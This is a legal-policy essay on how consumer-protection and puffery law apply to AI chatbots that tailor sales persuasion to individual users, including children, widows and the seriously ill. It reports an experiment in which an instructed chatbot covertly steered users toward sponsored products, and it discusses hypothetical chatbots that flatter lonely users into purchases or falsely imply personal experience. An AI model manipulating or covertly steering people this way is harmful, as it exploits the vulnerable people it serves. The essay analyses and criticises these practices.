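# Personalized persuasion by AI: where permitted exaggeration ends and exploiting a vulnerable person begins

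## Commercial persuasion by chatbots and the law that governs it

Personalized commercial persuasion by AI is the use of a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to promote a product with a message tailored to the person reading. Companies have personalized advertising for decades, mostly by choosing who sees which ad. A language model can also write a separate sales message for each reader and can use whatever that reader has told it.

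In consumer law, the treatment of exaggerated sales talk can depend on the audience. Puffery is exaggerated or subjective praise that the law does not treat as a factual claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, explained in its policy statement on deception that it generally leaves obvious boasts alone because ordinary consumers do not take them seriously (FTC, 1983). But when a seller aims a message at a particular group, the agency judges it by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and some groups may take a boast at face value. In a 1964 case against the toy maker Ideal Toy, the agency adopted a finding that children lack the age and experience to expect exaggeration.

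These rules seldom conflict in print and on television. A seller picks an audience when it buys ad space, and a regulator who sees a toy commercial during a cartoon can tell that it is aimed at children. A general-purpose chatbot has no ad space to indicate the intended audience. The same system answers a pharmacist, a ten-year-old and a recently widowed man, and it may have enough information about each of them to tell them apart. Whether "the best mattress you will ever own" is a harmless boast then depends on who is reading it, and the company running the chatbot may be better able than any regulator to find out who that is.

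### What a model can fit to one person

Tailoring means changing the content, tone or timing of a message to fit facts about one recipient. Some of those facts come from a stored profile. According to OpenAI's user guide *Ads in ChatGPT*, people who leave ad personalization on may see ads that draw on their past chats, the "memories" that ChatGPT keeps between sessions, and which ads they have hidden or clicked. A profile can also hold information the user never stated. For example, OpenAI estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals that include the usual hours of use, the age of the account and the general topics discussed. OpenAI does this to keep ads away from minors, but the same kind of estimate would be just as useful to a seller who wanted to find them.

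A model can also tailor its persuasion without a profile, because the user supplies the facts in conversation. Someone who asks for help with a eulogy, or with a budget after losing a job, has volunteered information a salesperson could use. OpenAI promotes this to advertisers. Its advertiser page promises "richer context signals" than keywords, and *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* tells marketers that users explain what matters to them and what constraints they face. If a user turns personalization off, OpenAI ignores other chats but still matches ads to the current one.

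Sensors in a phone, watch or pair of smart glasses can also pick up location, pulse, facial expression or strain in a voice. Of these, OpenAI lists only general location among the signals it uses for ads, so most of this is still only technically possible.

A model can adapt the content of its pitch to each person by choosing which product to bring up, which features to emphasize and what terms to offer. Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*, reported that Google was already letting advertisers use AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to direct promotions at shoppers who seem close to buying. Tone is even easier to vary, since a model can put the same facts briskly to one person and consolingly to another. Timing also matters, because a suggestion that would seem crass in reply to a first question may seem helpful after the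 person has confided in the model for ten minutes.

These changes differ in how easily an outsider can see them. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, arrange commercial influence in four tiers, starting with the mention of a product and going on to the framing of information, the redirection of what users do, and the slow shaping of what they prefer. They define the influence itself as a difference between two probabilities:

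P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences, c the context, and π the commercial intervention, for instance an instruction to favor one brand. The first term is the chance that the system recommends the product, or the user selects it, with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. Because u and c appear in both terms, the result applies to one person in one situation. An instruction that barely affects the average user may strongly affect a lonely one. Calculating the second term also requires running the system without the instruction, which the operator can do easily but an outsider usually cannot.

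An advertiser targeting a market segment, such as homeowners over sixty, writes one text or a handful of variants, so thousands of people see the same words. A competitor can complain about that text, and a regulator can test it on a panel of readers. The FTC usually judges an ad by the net impression the whole ad makes on a typical reader, which works well for such a text. A model, by contrast, composes a sales conversation once, for one reader, whose replies shape the next sentence, and the company may hold the only complete record.

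In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out that people can scroll past an ordinary online ad, block it or learn to recognize it, but in a chat, the model that answers their question may also pick the products and describe them. The researchers ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog, a fifth of which was secretly designated as sponsored. When the researchers told a chatbot to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top. This is steering, in which an assistant favors a sponsored product through its advice. The experiments show that chatbots can steer people when instructed to, but the large chatbot companies do not say that they sell this service.

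### Advertising and shopping in the major chatbots

The companies say they sell something more restrained. Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documentation of six services, and the table shows what they found in May 2026.

| Service | Paid advertising | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labeled ads below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Instant Checkout and a protocol for purchases |
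| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below answers, matched to the whole conversation | Copilot Checkout |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads above and below the AI summary, and within it in some countries | Shopping ads; separate shopping functions in AI Mode |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats; chats may shape ads on Meta's other platforms | Shopping mode |
| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | Instant Buy, for US users |
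| Claude (Anthropic) | None; Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free | No unsolicited product placements |

ChatGPT's ad program has grown fastest. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, its ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

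ChatGPT's ad system splits the work of persuasion between two companies, which matters for the legal questions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes software that turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads, while a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. OpenAI then weighs relevance against the advertisers' bids. The winning ad appears under the answer with a label, and OpenAI says that advertisers cannot alter the answer. A language model therefore helps choose the ad based on what the user has said, but it does not write the answer around the ad. The advertiser receives only totals, such as views and clicks. A company selling memorial jewelry would not learn that a particular viewer was a widow, even if she had said so in the chat that triggered the ad.

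OpenAI has set its own limits on advertising. It shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and none near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics." It does not name grief, loneliness or debt, though the wording could cover them. It also did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users on the Free plan can remove ads without paying if they accept fewer messages and features.

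Copilot comes closer to tailoring the words. Microsoft describes an "ad voice," a passage that introduces the ad by explaining how it relates to the conversation. But Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented service that auctions space inside the generated answer.

Google has quickly expanded ads and shopping in AI Mode since the spring. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that the company was bringing AI Mode ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, adding sponsored results to follow-up questions, when users have often narrowed down what they want. By December, shoppers in the US, Australia and India could also pay without leaving AI Mode (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*). Google's separate Gemini app had no documented ads in May, but that may change. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata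 sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) described a Google DeepMind job listing that revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations.

All of this concerns the big general-purpose assistants. Their advertising policies do not bind a shop that builds its own sales assistant on a language model and writes the instructions itself.

### The legal minimum

In the United States, the basic rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and makes no exception for statements written by software. Every state also has its own consumer protection laws.

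Deception has three elements. The first is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC need not show that a customer was actually misled. It looks at the whole course of dealing, which for a chatbot would mean the whole conversation. An omission counts when it leaves a false impression uncorrected.

The next element in American law is how a reasonable consumer would interpret the sales message. The interpretation has to be reasonable in the circumstances, but it need not be the only one or even the most common. A practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive.

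Finally, the point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material too.

None of these elements concerns the seller's state of mind, and federal courts have held that good faith is no defense. Intent can still make a case easier, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the seller intended it. Since intent isn't required, nobody has to settle what a language model "meant." If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a herbal tea cures insomnia, it does not matter that no one at the company wrote or wanted the sentence.

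The FTC's guide for businesses requires advertisers to have proof for their claims before an ad runs. This is harder for a shop whose chatbot improvises, because the chatbot can make claims that no one has checked. In deciding whether to act, the FTC weighs how far an ad represents a pattern of deception rather than a dispute between one customer and one business. It is therefore unlikely to pursue a single bad conversation. An instruction that produced the same claim in thousands of conversations would be a much stronger case.

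Deception law also doesn't cover every harmful use of tailoring. A tailored message can be entirely true, omit nothing important, and still reach someone when they are least able to refuse. In American law, a complaint about such a message falls mainly under the ban on unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

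The European Union's main instrument is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which member states write into national law and enforce through their own authorities and courts. It governs how traders promote, sell and supply products to consumers. It prohibits misleading actions and omissions, as well as aggressive practices, which work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A blacklist names practices that are always unfair, and a general clause prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behavior. The usual standard is the average consumer, the counterpart of the American reasonable consumer. The directive permits ordinary advertising exaggeration and has a separate provision for consumers who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. As in America, a practice can be unlawful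 without intent. In a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company that gave a subscriber a wrong date, the EU's Court of Justice held that it made no difference whether the error was deliberate.

Neither Section 5 nor the UCPD covers political speech. Section 5 applies to acts "in or affecting commerce," and the UCPD applies to practices connected with selling products to consumers. A chatbot that tailors an argument for a candidate to a voter's fears falls outside both because it isn't selling the voter a product, though it may be restricted by election law or a company's own policy. OpenAI, for example, does not currently accept political ads in ChatGPT.

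## Puffery: which exaggerations the law permits, and when trust removes the permission

Both Section 5 and the UCPD leave sellers some room to exaggerate. American courts permit puffery for two reasons, which they often conflate. They may allow a claim because nobody could prove it true or false (the proof test) or because nobody would take it seriously (the belief test).

In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), a case about an advertising slogan, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit described puffery as either a boast on which "no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying" or a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to opinion. A statement of fact, by contrast, can be checked against evidence.

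For most slogans, the two tests give the same result. The law review article *Legal Tolerance toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense* gives an example from advertising for a lamp, in which "far brighter" counted as puffery but "35,000 candle power" did not. A laboratory can measure candle power, and a buyer who reads the figure will probably assume that someone has measured it.

The tests disagree when people disbelieve a claim that can be checked, or believe one that can't. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, gives the example of a shop that promises "the cheapest prices in the universe." Prices are easy to check, yet a court may dismiss the promise as too exaggerated to believe. Calling a rental cottage "charming" is the reverse case, because nobody can disprove it but many people may believe it.

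The term "1080p" describes how a television screen draws its picture, and an engineer can check whether a set does this. In 2008 a federal court in California nevertheless accepted that the term was puffery on a Mitsubishi set, because it thought ordinary buyers would not recognize a specific claim in it. That reasoning gives sellers more freedom when their customers understand less. A year later a Michigan court considered Sony sets that could not display a 1080p signal, and pointed out that Sony had put the term on a specification sheet for consumers. Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the California court was wrong, because buyers can rely on a technical term without understanding it, just as they take statins without knowing how the drugs work.

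Tushnet would drop exaggeration as a separate defense. Judges have no evidence about which claims consumers ignore, and seldom admit any, but they are well qualified to decide which claims a court could test. If an insurer promises to save you a million dollars, she would ask whether a substantial number of people take this to mean a significant saving, and whether that message is false.

The choice of test matters a good deal for chatbots. The proof test depends mostly on the claim, so it should give much the same answer for a pharmacist and a ten-year-old. The belief test depends on who is listening, so tailoring causes trouble mainly for that test. It assumes a typical listener, but the seller may have deliberately avoided typical listeners.

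### How regulators draw the line

The FTC uses some of each. Besides obvious boasts, it generally doesn't challenge subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, or honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. The puffery cases it cites in its 1983 statement show how narrow the exception can be.

In *Pfizer* (1972), the agency described puffing as the kind of advertising theme for which neither it nor the consumer "would expect documentation." In *Wilmington Chemical* (1966), it allowed sellers "some latitude" but did not let them credit goods with benefits they lack. It also said that a statement made to deceive cannot be mere puffing, which gives the seller's purpose more weight than it usually has in deception law. If a shop tells its chatbot to call a product a miracle because it knows some customers will believe it, the shop has probably lost the puffery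 defense.

In *Jay Norris* (1978), a company that had sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery. The FTC conceded that people use "miracle" for things "short of changing water into wine." But it decided that the phrase, alongside the company's other grossly exaggerated claims, would make consumers more inclined to believe that this antenna was better than other kinds.

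An opinion can also be unlawful if the speaker does not honestly hold it, misstates his qualifications or the basis for it, or gives it in a way that listeners reasonably take as a statement of fact. The rule about the basis is the easiest to apply to a language model because it does not require deciding whether a model can honestly hold an opinion. A chatbot that writes "I find this mattress really supportive" falsely implies that it has lain on mattresses.

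Readers can take vague words to mean something specific. Tushnet reports that when the FTC studied "green" and "eco-friendly," 61% of consumers took such claims to mean that a product contained recycled materials, 53% that it was biodegradable, and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. The agency therefore advises marketers not to make such claims without qualification, because they are unlikely to be able to prove every reasonable interpretation. The meaning may be even clearer in a chat. If a user has just said that she wants to avoid plastic, she has good reason to read "a really green choice" as a claim about plastic.

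In Europe, Article 5(3) of the UCPD preserves the common and legitimate advertising practice of making exaggerated statements, or statements "not meant to be taken literally." This is closer to the belief test, though it refers to the advertiser's intention as well as raising the question of how people understand the words. The drafters put this sentence at the end of the paragraph that protects vulnerable consumers, so they had both ideas in mind, but they did not explain what should happen when a seller knows that a particular reader will take a boast literally.

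### How a reason can turn a boast into a claim

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets companies challenge a competitor's false advertising, and a jury found the slogan misleading. The Fifth Circuit held that the slogan on its own was puffery, because nobody can measure "better" in a matter of taste.

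But Papa John's had also run ads comparing its sauce and dough with those of its rivals. It used fresh-packed tomatoes and filtered water, while Pizza Hut used remanufactured paste and tap water. Pizza Hut admitted this was true but argued that it made no difference to the pizza, and the court found enough evidence for the jury to agree. Next to those ads, the slogan was no longer just an opinion, because Papa John's had "given definition to the word 'better.'" A reasonable customer would now take the slogan to mean that the pizza was better because of the tomatoes, the dough and the water.

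Pizza Hut still lost, because it could not show that the misleading message affected what people bought. A study by Papa John's found that 48% of respondents thought it had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might have formed that view by eating the pizza. The court also did not accept the Papa John's executives' alleged wish to create this impression as evidence that it had influenced anyone. The FTC could have established more easily that the message mattered to buyers, because it infers materiality from intent.

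A sales chatbot is likely to repeat Papa John's mistake many times a day. A shopper who is told that a mattress is "the best mattress you will ever own" can ask the chatbot why, which a driver passing a billboard can't do. Almost any answer, such as denser foam or a cooler cover, gives "best" a meaning that somebody can check. Even a true answer can mislead if the feature it cites, like Papa John's filtered water, makes no difference.

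### Whether people really discount boasts

The belief test rests on a psychological assumption that marketing researchers have tested. Hoffman (2006) summarizes several of their studies in a law review article, *The Best Puffery Article Ever*. In 1980 Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll examined claims from national commercials and found that people believed 39.6% of the puffs on average. 69% believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice." In a later study the same researchers found that people believed puffs such as "makes hair look terrific" about as often as factual claims such as "helps control dandruff."

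Hoffman also cites a 2002 study by Perry Haan and Cal Berkey that compared different strengths of praise, from "good" to "best." Around 40% of respondents found such claims believable and around 30% found them unbelievable, with little difference between modest and extravagant ones. People were noticeably more skeptical only of whimsical lines, such as "There's a smile in every Hershey Bar." If consumers discounted boasts in proportion to their size, as the belief test assumes, fewer people should have believed "best" than "good."

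These percentages are high by the standards of advertising law. According to Tushnet, almost any court would act if an ad deceived 25% of consumers. However, people who believe a claim, such as that a shampoo lathers nicely, may be right. The surveys suggest that people do not simply ignore puffery, but they do not measure how often it harms anyone.

In one experiment, researchers brewed coffee to be especially bitter and told some participants beforehand that it had "no bitterness." After drinking it, those participants were more likely than the others to believe that it wasn't bitter. This casts some doubt on the economists' argument, which Hoffman also discusses, that disappointed customers will learn to disbelieve boasts. Haan and Berkey likewise found that experience with a product was the most important factor in whether people believed the praise for it.

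Exaggeration may also influence people who don't believe it, as Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019) point out in *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*. British regulators define puffery as obvious exaggeration that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, but a person may still choose "TurboFast" broadband because the name suggests a better product. The researchers asked 367 adults in Ireland to choose between fictional providers. At each speed, one provider had a technical-sounding slogan such as "Lightning Fast" and a higher price, while the other had an ordinary slogan such as "Great Value." Although the ads gave the actual speeds, 21% of participants picked the more expensive of two equally fast offers. This part of the experiment had no offers without slogans for comparison, so some of that 21% may just have been careless.

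A follow-up task did include a version without slogans, and the results were less uniform. Participants who had earlier chosen a fast connection moved toward faster and costlier packages when the top package had either kind of slogan. Those who had chosen a slow connection moved toward cheaper packages when the slogan sounded technical. The researchers hadn't predicted this split, so it needs to be replicated. It fits a study described in a University of Illinois release, in which baffling technical claims could put people off if they suspected manipulation.

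If it is right, the average effect of a boast will understate how strongly the boast can affect some customers. A broadband company that prints one ad saying "Lightning Fast" will attract some customers and repel others, but a chatbot could use the phrase only with the customers it attracts.

Field studies have found smaller effects. Michael Thomas, a researcher at the University of Missouri, analyzed more than 219,000 Airbnb listings whose hosts had changed the description but not the property. *Why 'charming' matters* (University of Missouri, 2026) reports that adding words such as "cozy" or "lovely" raised bookings by about 0.2%, roughly as much as adding an objective detail. Thomas found no sign of regret in the guests' reviews. That is only mildly reassuring, because the wording attracted about one guest in 500, whose disappointment would hardly show.

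Buyers with more at stake may react differently. Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025) reports that, among more than 2,100 online businesses for sale on the marketplace Flippa, those with puffery in their listings sold about 12% faster but for 66% less. Buyers may treat boasting as a bad sign, or sellers may boast more when their business is weak or they are in a hurry. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

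Puffery might work even on a buyer who believes none of it. *Puffery as Occlusion*, by Bao, Dukes and Xiao, presents a theoretical model in which puffery carries no information but still affects purchases if the buyer has limited attention and already leans toward the seller's product. Both conditions are plausible for someone who asks a chatbot about a product late at night.

So the courts' assumption is generally wrong, although an ordinary boast probably does little harm. Hoffman was more worried about how sellers would respond to the rule. If the legal test is only whether consumers as a group would believe a puff, a seller can aim it at the minority who will and remain immune because everyone else is skeptical. He wrote this in 2006, when finding that minority took market research. A chatbot may find these people one at a time by asking what they are looking for and why.

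Hoffman compares puffery to a factory that makes something useful but also pollutes. Boasts can make people happier with what they buy, and he grants that buyers partly want "hope itself." But boasts also leave some buyers with false beliefs, and sellers don't bear that harm. He would shift part of the burden of proof to sellers so that they have to weigh the harm before they boast. The idea arguably suits chatbots better than television, because a company that keeps its chat records can find out what each customer believed much more easily than a customer can.

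### When the parties are not equals

Puffery began as a rule about two people bargaining. Ivan Preston, whose historical work Tushnet summarizes, argued that nineteenth-century courts refused to help buyers who could easily have checked a seller's statement, but gave a remedy to those who could not check. This later became a rule that consumers treat certain claims as meaningless, and courts applied it to mass advertising, where people have no time to investigate most of what they hear.

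Judge Learned Hand explained the older reasoning in the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918). Simmons, a furniture maker, had sold its vacuum cleaner business to Vulcan Metals for $75,000, including the patents, the tools and the machines it had already made. The cleaners ran on water pressure and turned out to be nearly worthless. Vulcan claimed that Simmons had lied about how well they worked and whether it had ever tried to sell them.

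Hand found the usual distinction between opinion and fact unconvincing. A person who gives an opinion asserts that he believes it, so a rule that excuses a knowingly false opinion excuses a false statement of fact. For Hand, the question was whether the buyer could reasonably rely on the opinion, which depended on whether the parties stood "on an equality." A chemist's opinion of a compound should count for more when he gives it to a layman than to another chemist who has had a full chance to examine the compound.

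Hand then explained why the law tolerates dealers' talk. He wrote that there are some kinds of talk "which no sensible man takes seriously." Neither the seller nor the buyer believes the seller's praise, and each of them knows this. Hand admitted that such talk still puts the buyer in a "compliant temper," though by a subtler process than persuading him that it is true. Much of the later research on puffery could be read as an attempt to identify that process.

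Vulcan lost its claim over Simmons's general praise of the cleaners, even if Simmons knew the praise was false, because Vulcan had been free to test them and was buying a whole business. Hand added that the answer might be different if a manufacturer were praising its product to a customer. But the Second Circuit thought a jury should consider the statement that nobody had tried to sell the machines, because it was a factual claim that could well have affected Vulcan's decision to buy.

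The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, later organized these ideas in its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Section 538A defines an opinion as a belief that the speaker expresses without certainty, or a judgment about a matter such as quality or value. Under Section 539, a listener may sometimes reasonably take an opinion to imply facts, for instance that the speaker knows enough facts to justify it. The commentary to that section still makes allowance for sellers and describes their habit of exaggerating as "a well recognized fact."

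Section 542 applies when the speaker is the other party to the deal. Normally, a buyer is not justified in relying on the seller's opinion alone. But on a point that matters to the deal, the buyer may rely on it if the seller claims special knowledge that the buyer lacks, has a relationship of trust with the buyer, has successfully set out to win the buyer's confidence, or has some other special reason to expect the buyer to rely on the opinion. The FTC cites the special-knowledge exception to explain why it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact.

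Under Section 538, a point is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knows that this listener will consider it important because of "his or her own peculiarities." Suppose a widow tells a shop's chatbot that her husband came from Donegal, and it replies that a certain sweater was knitted there. Most buyers would not care where the sweater came from, but she does, and she has explained why. If the statement is a lie, the seller can't defend itself by saying that an ordinary customer would have ignored it.

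These rules apply to private fraud lawsuits, where it matters what the speaker knew. A company might argue that it knew nothing about Donegal because no employee had read the chat. Courts would have to decide whether information in a company's system counts as the company's knowledge. It would be odd to let a firm use that information to choose its sales pitch and then deny having it.

### The dance lessons

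*Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc.*, decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal in 1968, is the best-known illustration of these rules. Audrey Vokes was a 51-year-old widow without family who hoped that dancing would give her a "new interest in life." In February 1961 she went to a party at a dance school in Clearwater, where the staff praised her grace and sold her eight half-hour lessons for $14.50. In less than sixteen months she bought fourteen courses, totaling 2,302 hours, for $31,090.45.

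According to her complaint, the school used constant flattery to keep her buying lessons. It told her that she was improving quickly and would become a beautiful dancer, gave her "dance aptitude tests" to work out how many more hours she needed, and sold her a series of ranks. The Silver Standard, for example, took 926 hours and cost $12,501.35. The school sold her another 175 hours so that she could join a trip to Mexico, although she still had more than 1,200 hours unused. She alleged that the school knew she had no aptitude for dance and had trouble hearing the beat.

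The school answered that all this was opinion and sales puffery. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Florida District Court of Appeal reinstated it. The court explained that the rule that only false statements of fact count does not apply when there is a relationship of trust, the speaker has used a trick, the parties are not dealing at arm's length, or the listener has no equal chance to find out the truth. It added that a statement by someone with superior knowledge may be one of fact even if it would be opinion between equals, and that once the school chose to comment on her progress, it had to tell the whole truth about it.

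Because the appeal was about the dismissal, the court assumed that Mrs. Vokes's account was accurate. It decided that she was entitled to a trial, but did not decide whether the school had cheated her.

### Whether an assistant is more like the dance school or a billboard

An assistant that answers the question "Which of these should I buy?" could resemble a billboard, which shows everyone the same words. It could also resemble the dance school, which watched one woman dance, told her what it claimed to see, and used that to sell her more lessons.

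In terms of knowledge, the assistant is more like the school. People usually ask it because they don't know, and it writes as if it had compared the whole market. The best objection comes from Hand's reasoning that Vulcan lost because it could have tested the cleaners. Similarly, a chatbot user can find reviews, rival shops or another chatbot within seconds. That objection is good for prices and screen sizes, but much less convincing when checking would mean repeating the comparison the user asked the assistant to make, or when the truth comes out only after months of use. Section 542 also covers a speaker who merely claims special knowledge, so it doesn't help the seller that the chatbot may have little real expertise in mattresses.

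Hand's excuse for dealers' talk also requires both sides to know that it is dealers' talk. Readers of a labeled ad under a ChatGPT answer know this, or at least have been warned, so the ad is like a billboard. They have no such reason to discount a recommendation in the answer itself. If someone has secretly paid for that recommendation, as in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the user cannot discount it as the excuse requires.

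In that situation puffery may not be much of a defense anyway. The FTC requires paid endorsers to disclose the payment even if they offer only an opinion, such as that a hair color looks fabulous on them. A court can find out who paid for the praise even though it can't test the opinion itself. Tushnet points out that the disclosure rule would make no sense if people ignored such praise.

Still, many sales assistants make clear whom they work for. A customer who opens a chat on a mattress company's website knows whose mattresses it will recommend, so it seems she can discount general praise as she would in a showroom. Mrs. Vokes also knew that the dance school sold dance lessons, but the school went beyond ordinary selling when it offered to judge how many she needed. A chatbot that asks twelve questions about your sleep and then tells you which mattress you need is doing something similar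 to an aptitude test.

It also matters whether the praise is about the product or the customer. The school made claims about Mrs. Vokes herself, and tailoring likewise makes sales talk more about the customer, turning "our best mattress" into "the best mattress for your hip." On its own, "perfect for you" is still as much a puff as "best in town," because shop assistants have always told people that a coat was made for them, and most shoppers discount it.

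A chatbot often has more information on which to base a recommendation. If a customer has mentioned a bad hip and the chatbot gives the hip as its reason for recommending a mattress, she can reasonably infer, as in Section 539, that the hip affected the recommendation. That inference is false if the system would have recommended the same mattress to anybody. The company can check this by running the conversation again without mentioning the hip.

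The comparison with the school is weakest on trust built up over time. The school worked on Mrs. Vokes for more than a year, while most shopping chats last a few minutes. Developers also make chatbots friendly for reasons mostly unrelated to sales. If a warm manner were enough to remove the protection for puffery, every pleasant salesperson would lose it. Mrs. Vokes described much more than warmth, because the school knew its compliments were false, and they kept leading to another contract while she had hundreds of hours left. A companion app could come close to the school's conduct if it told a lonely subscriber every evening how much progress he was making, then sold him a more expensive plan when he had barely used his current one.

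Even so, her case depended on the flattery being false. If Mrs. Vokes had been a gifted dancer, she would have had much less to complain about, no matter how lonely she was or how well the school understood that. She also had $31,090.45 at stake, enough to justify hiring lawyers and appealing. Someone who overpays by $40 for a pillow on a chatbot's advice has little reason to sue, even if fraud law would support her claim.

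## Vulnerable audiences: children, older people and the seriously ill

Someone who lost $40 on a pillow would not bother to sue, but a regulator can act because it can add up the losses of thousands of buyers. It then has to decide whose understanding of the sales talk counts. American and European law both start with an ordinary consumer, but when a seller addresses a group that is easier to mislead, both consider an ordinary member of that group instead.

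### The American target-audience rule

The target-audience rule in the FTC's 1983 policy statement covers groups "such as children, the elderly, or the terminally ill." The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the group would react, so a toy company is not responsible for everything an unusually gullible child might believe.

The reasoning goes back at least to *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), in which the FTC refused to hold advertisers liable for every strange misunderstanding. An American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC compared those few people with "the class of persons to whom the representation is addressed," not with the whole population. Narrowing that class can make an eccentric interpretation a common one, because a mistake that hardly any adult makes may be normal at the age of six.

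The FTC was less careful about whether a message must target a group or only affect it. In its summary, it applied the rule to a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" the group, but in the detailed explanation it mentioned only targeting. The difference hardly matters for a toy commercial, but it could matter a lot for a general-purpose chatbot, which may affect a child it wasn't aimed at.

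In note 29 the FTC added that the groups it listed "are merely examples," and that other groups may qualify depending on the facts. One case it cites, *Porter & Dietsch* (1977), concerned a weight-loss product. There the FTC called promises of weight loss without dieting "the Siren's call" to overweight people who dreaded a diet. These people are presumably as skeptical as anyone else about other products, such as mattresses, and need special consideration only when a product promises something they badly want. By that reasoning, recently widowed or lonely people could be a special audience for some products, though the FTC gave no such example and did not say whether a group could be as small as one person.

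### Toys, cures and prescription drugs

In *Ideal Toy*, the FTC concluded that children are not equipped "to anticipate or appreciate" exaggeration, which are two different abilities. A child who has never been disappointed by a toy may not anticipate exaggeration, while another may have heard that commercials exaggerate and still not appreciate what that means for the toy on the screen. A warning might help the first child more than the second.

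The conclusion was about claims that were already false or misleading. The case is therefore good authority against a toy company that says everybody discounts its boasts, but it does not establish that an otherwise harmless boast becomes unlawful whenever a child hears it. If a company advertised a toy car as "the fastest car in the world," the FTC would still have to show that children take this as a claim about speed, that the claim is false, and that it affects what they want or what their parents buy.

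The *Travel King* case (1975) involved trips to the Philippines for "psychic surgery," in which healers pretended to operate with their bare hands. According to the judge's summary of the complaint, the sellers exploited the hopes and frustrations of seriously ill people and their families. Patients might give up conventional treatment and die sooner, or spend a lot of money and endure the journey for an operation that did not exist.

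A healthy reader might find surgery without a knife too ridiculous to believe. If a court applied the belief test to that reader, it could excuse the claim even though the claim is cruel precisely because desperate people might believe it. Under the target-audience rule, the court instead considers how an ordinary sick person would react. The FTC thought that terminally ill people might be especially susceptible to exaggerated cure claims. It cited no psychological research for this, but patients who have run out of good treatments have an obvious reason to hope such claims are true.

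The rule can also favor the seller. The FTC would judge a prescription drug ad directed at doctors by what doctors know, so the company need not explain every technical term. But an ad can also mislead doctors because of their expertise. A patient may hear "clinically superior" as ordinary praise, while a doctor may reasonably infer that the company has run a trial comparing the drug with its rivals. If a chatbot promotes the drug to both, wording suitable for one may therefore mislead the other.

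### When children recognize persuasion

A listener can discount a boast only if he knows that somebody is trying to persuade him, and young children often do not know this about advertising. In *Children and Commercial Persuasion* (1974), Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter interviewed schoolboys about television commercials. About 53% of first-graders recognized that commercials are meant to persuade people, compared with 87% of third-graders and 99% of fifth-graders.

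Interviews may underestimate children who understand more than they can explain. In 1980 Thomas Donohue and colleagues showed children aged two to six a cereal commercial and asked them to point to a picture of what it was meant to get them to do. About 80% chose the shopping scene. But there were only two pictures, so half of the children could have been right by guessing. When Carole Macklin later gave preschoolers four pictures, about 80% chose wrongly, roughly what guessing would produce.

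A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2004 and concluded that children under about eight generally do not understand persuasive intent. Older children may not use what they know. Merrie Brucks and colleagues found in 1988 that nine- and ten-year-olds seldom questioned a commercial unless something reminded them of what commercials are for.

All of these studies were about television, where commercials have their own breaks, music and characters. A child who asks a chatbot which skateboard to buy may get a recommendation in the same place and tone as help with fractions. Eight-year-olds are therefore probably too young to notice selling in a chat, but the television studies don't show how much older a child would need to be.

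### The FTC's attempt to restrict children's television advertising

In 1978 the FTC's staff proposed banning all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children under eight, who were too young to understand its purpose. For somewhat older children, they proposed banning ads for the sugary foods that posed the greatest risk to teeth. Companies advertising other sugary foods to children would have had to pay for nutritional messages. Broadcasters, advertisers and food companies fought the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial called the agency a "national nanny."

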